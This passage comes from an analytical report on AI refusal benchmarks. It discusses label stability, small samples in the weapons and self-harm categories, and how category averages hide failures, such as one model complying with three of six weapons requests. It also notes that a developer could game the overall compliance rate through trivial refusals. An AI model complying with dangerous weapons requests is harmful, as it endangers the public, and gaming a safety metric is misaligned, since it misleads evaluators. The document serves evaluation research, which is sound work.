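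Self-harm requests had the highest stability index, but there were only 15 of them. Their 300 answers would include about three that differed from the most common label. None of the 15 requests was unstable, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of unstable self-harm requests at 18%. This limit is far below the 89.3% for copyright but close to the 22% for hacking, so the data clearly separate self-harm from copyright but only weakly from the other categories.

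The weapons results in the May 2026 test are even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a non-compliance rate of 50%, which seems alarmingly low for indiscriminate weapons, but the published totals show that this was three of only six answers. The provider's filter had blocked the other four requests, and counting those as refusals would raise the rate to 70%. The judge also refused to classify some answers about weapons, which removed more results from the category. The three compliant answers still need an explanation, though they may concern borderline requests, and six answers are too few to rank Claude's categories.

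Larsen also found that requests with obvious danger words had slightly more stable labels, but the correlation was 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation between requests. This could help explain why labels were stable for self-harm requests and not for copyright requests, since a request for song lyrics contains no such words. But hacking requests often contain a danger word, and 22% of them were still unstable.

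The data suggest that harmless requests are the main explanation for the results on religious writing, and that models do give split answers to copyright requests. The data don't show whether the weapons results come from an unclear boundary or from small samples, or whether the copyright results come from an unclear boundary or from labeling problems. To tell these explanations apart, testers would need to draw repeated answers from the same models in every category, have people rate how harmful each request is, and measure the judge's errors separately by category.

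### What an average over categories hides

Suppose a test has 20 categories of ten requests, and each model gives one greedy answer to each request. Model A complies with all ten requests for help with chemical weapons and refuses everything else. Model B complies with all ten requests for religious posts and refuses everything else. Model C complies with one of the ten requests in each of 15 mild categories.

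| Model | Refusal rate, one greedy answer per request | Lowest refusal rate in any category |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% (chemical weapons) |
| B | 95% | 0% (religious posts) |
| C | 92.5% | 90% |

A and B have the same overall rate, and by that measure A looks safer than C. The lowest category rate shows A's failure, but it is also the same for A and B, so readers need to know which category it comes from.

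In the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 did not comply in 88% of its answers overall, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Much of the difference comes from categories such as advice, where GPT-4o's rate was 20%, and defamation, where it was 42%. On weapons, GPT-4o refused all ten requests, while Opus 4.6 complied with three of the six that got past the filter. Opus 4.6 therefore did worse on weapons despite its higher overall rate, even counting the filter's blocks as refusals.

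Averages are harder to interpret when categories contain different numbers of requests. Larsen's set of 876 requests has 15 about self-harm and more than seven times as many about copyright. If a model went from refusing every self-harm request to complying with all of them, its overall compliance would rise by only 1.7 percentage points. Copyright requests contribute about 5.9 points at their measured rate. A developer could therefore reduce overall compliance considerably by training the model to refuse requests for song lyrics, without making it any less likely to help with something dangerous.

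Xie and colleagues found the same imbalance in older test sets, which had less than a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. To correct this, they gave every category ten requests. Equal numbers prevent common subjects from dominating the average, but they also give a failure on tax advice the same weight as one on terrorism. Ten requests are also too few to show that a model reliably refuses requests in a category. If a model refuses all ten, it could still comply with up to 26% of similar requests, at 95% confidence.

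### Why a small gap can matter more

A small gap can cause more harm than a large one. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for legal advice and ten for help with a weapon that could kill many people. The model claims to refuse both kinds but complies with 50% of the first and 1% of the second. On average, it gives legal advice 500 times and help with the weapon 0.1 times. If one answer about the weapon does 10,000 times as much harm as one piece of legal advice, the expected harm from the weapon requests is twice as large.

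The factor of 10,000 is invented, and any such weight is a judgment about harm that can't be derived from refusal tests. But giving every category the same weight is also a judgment, and it is hard to defend when the categories include both religious posts and terrorism.

Small gaps in serious categories matter more when people can try repeatedly. Someone who sends the weapon request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once, if the attempts are independent. For the legal question, the chance is already 50% on the first try, so repetition adds less. None of the five studies drew enough answers per request to reliably detect a 1% chance of getting help, so even their strongest categories could contain such failures.

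Mittal argues that accurate self-reports matter most for ambiguous categories, because people can't guess what a model will do there. This is a fair point about trust, since a claim that a model always refuses would mislead someone deciding whether to use it for religious writing. The priority is different for preventing harm, but a tester can serve both purposes by publishing the result for every category and specifying before the test in which categories a gap would count as a safety failure.
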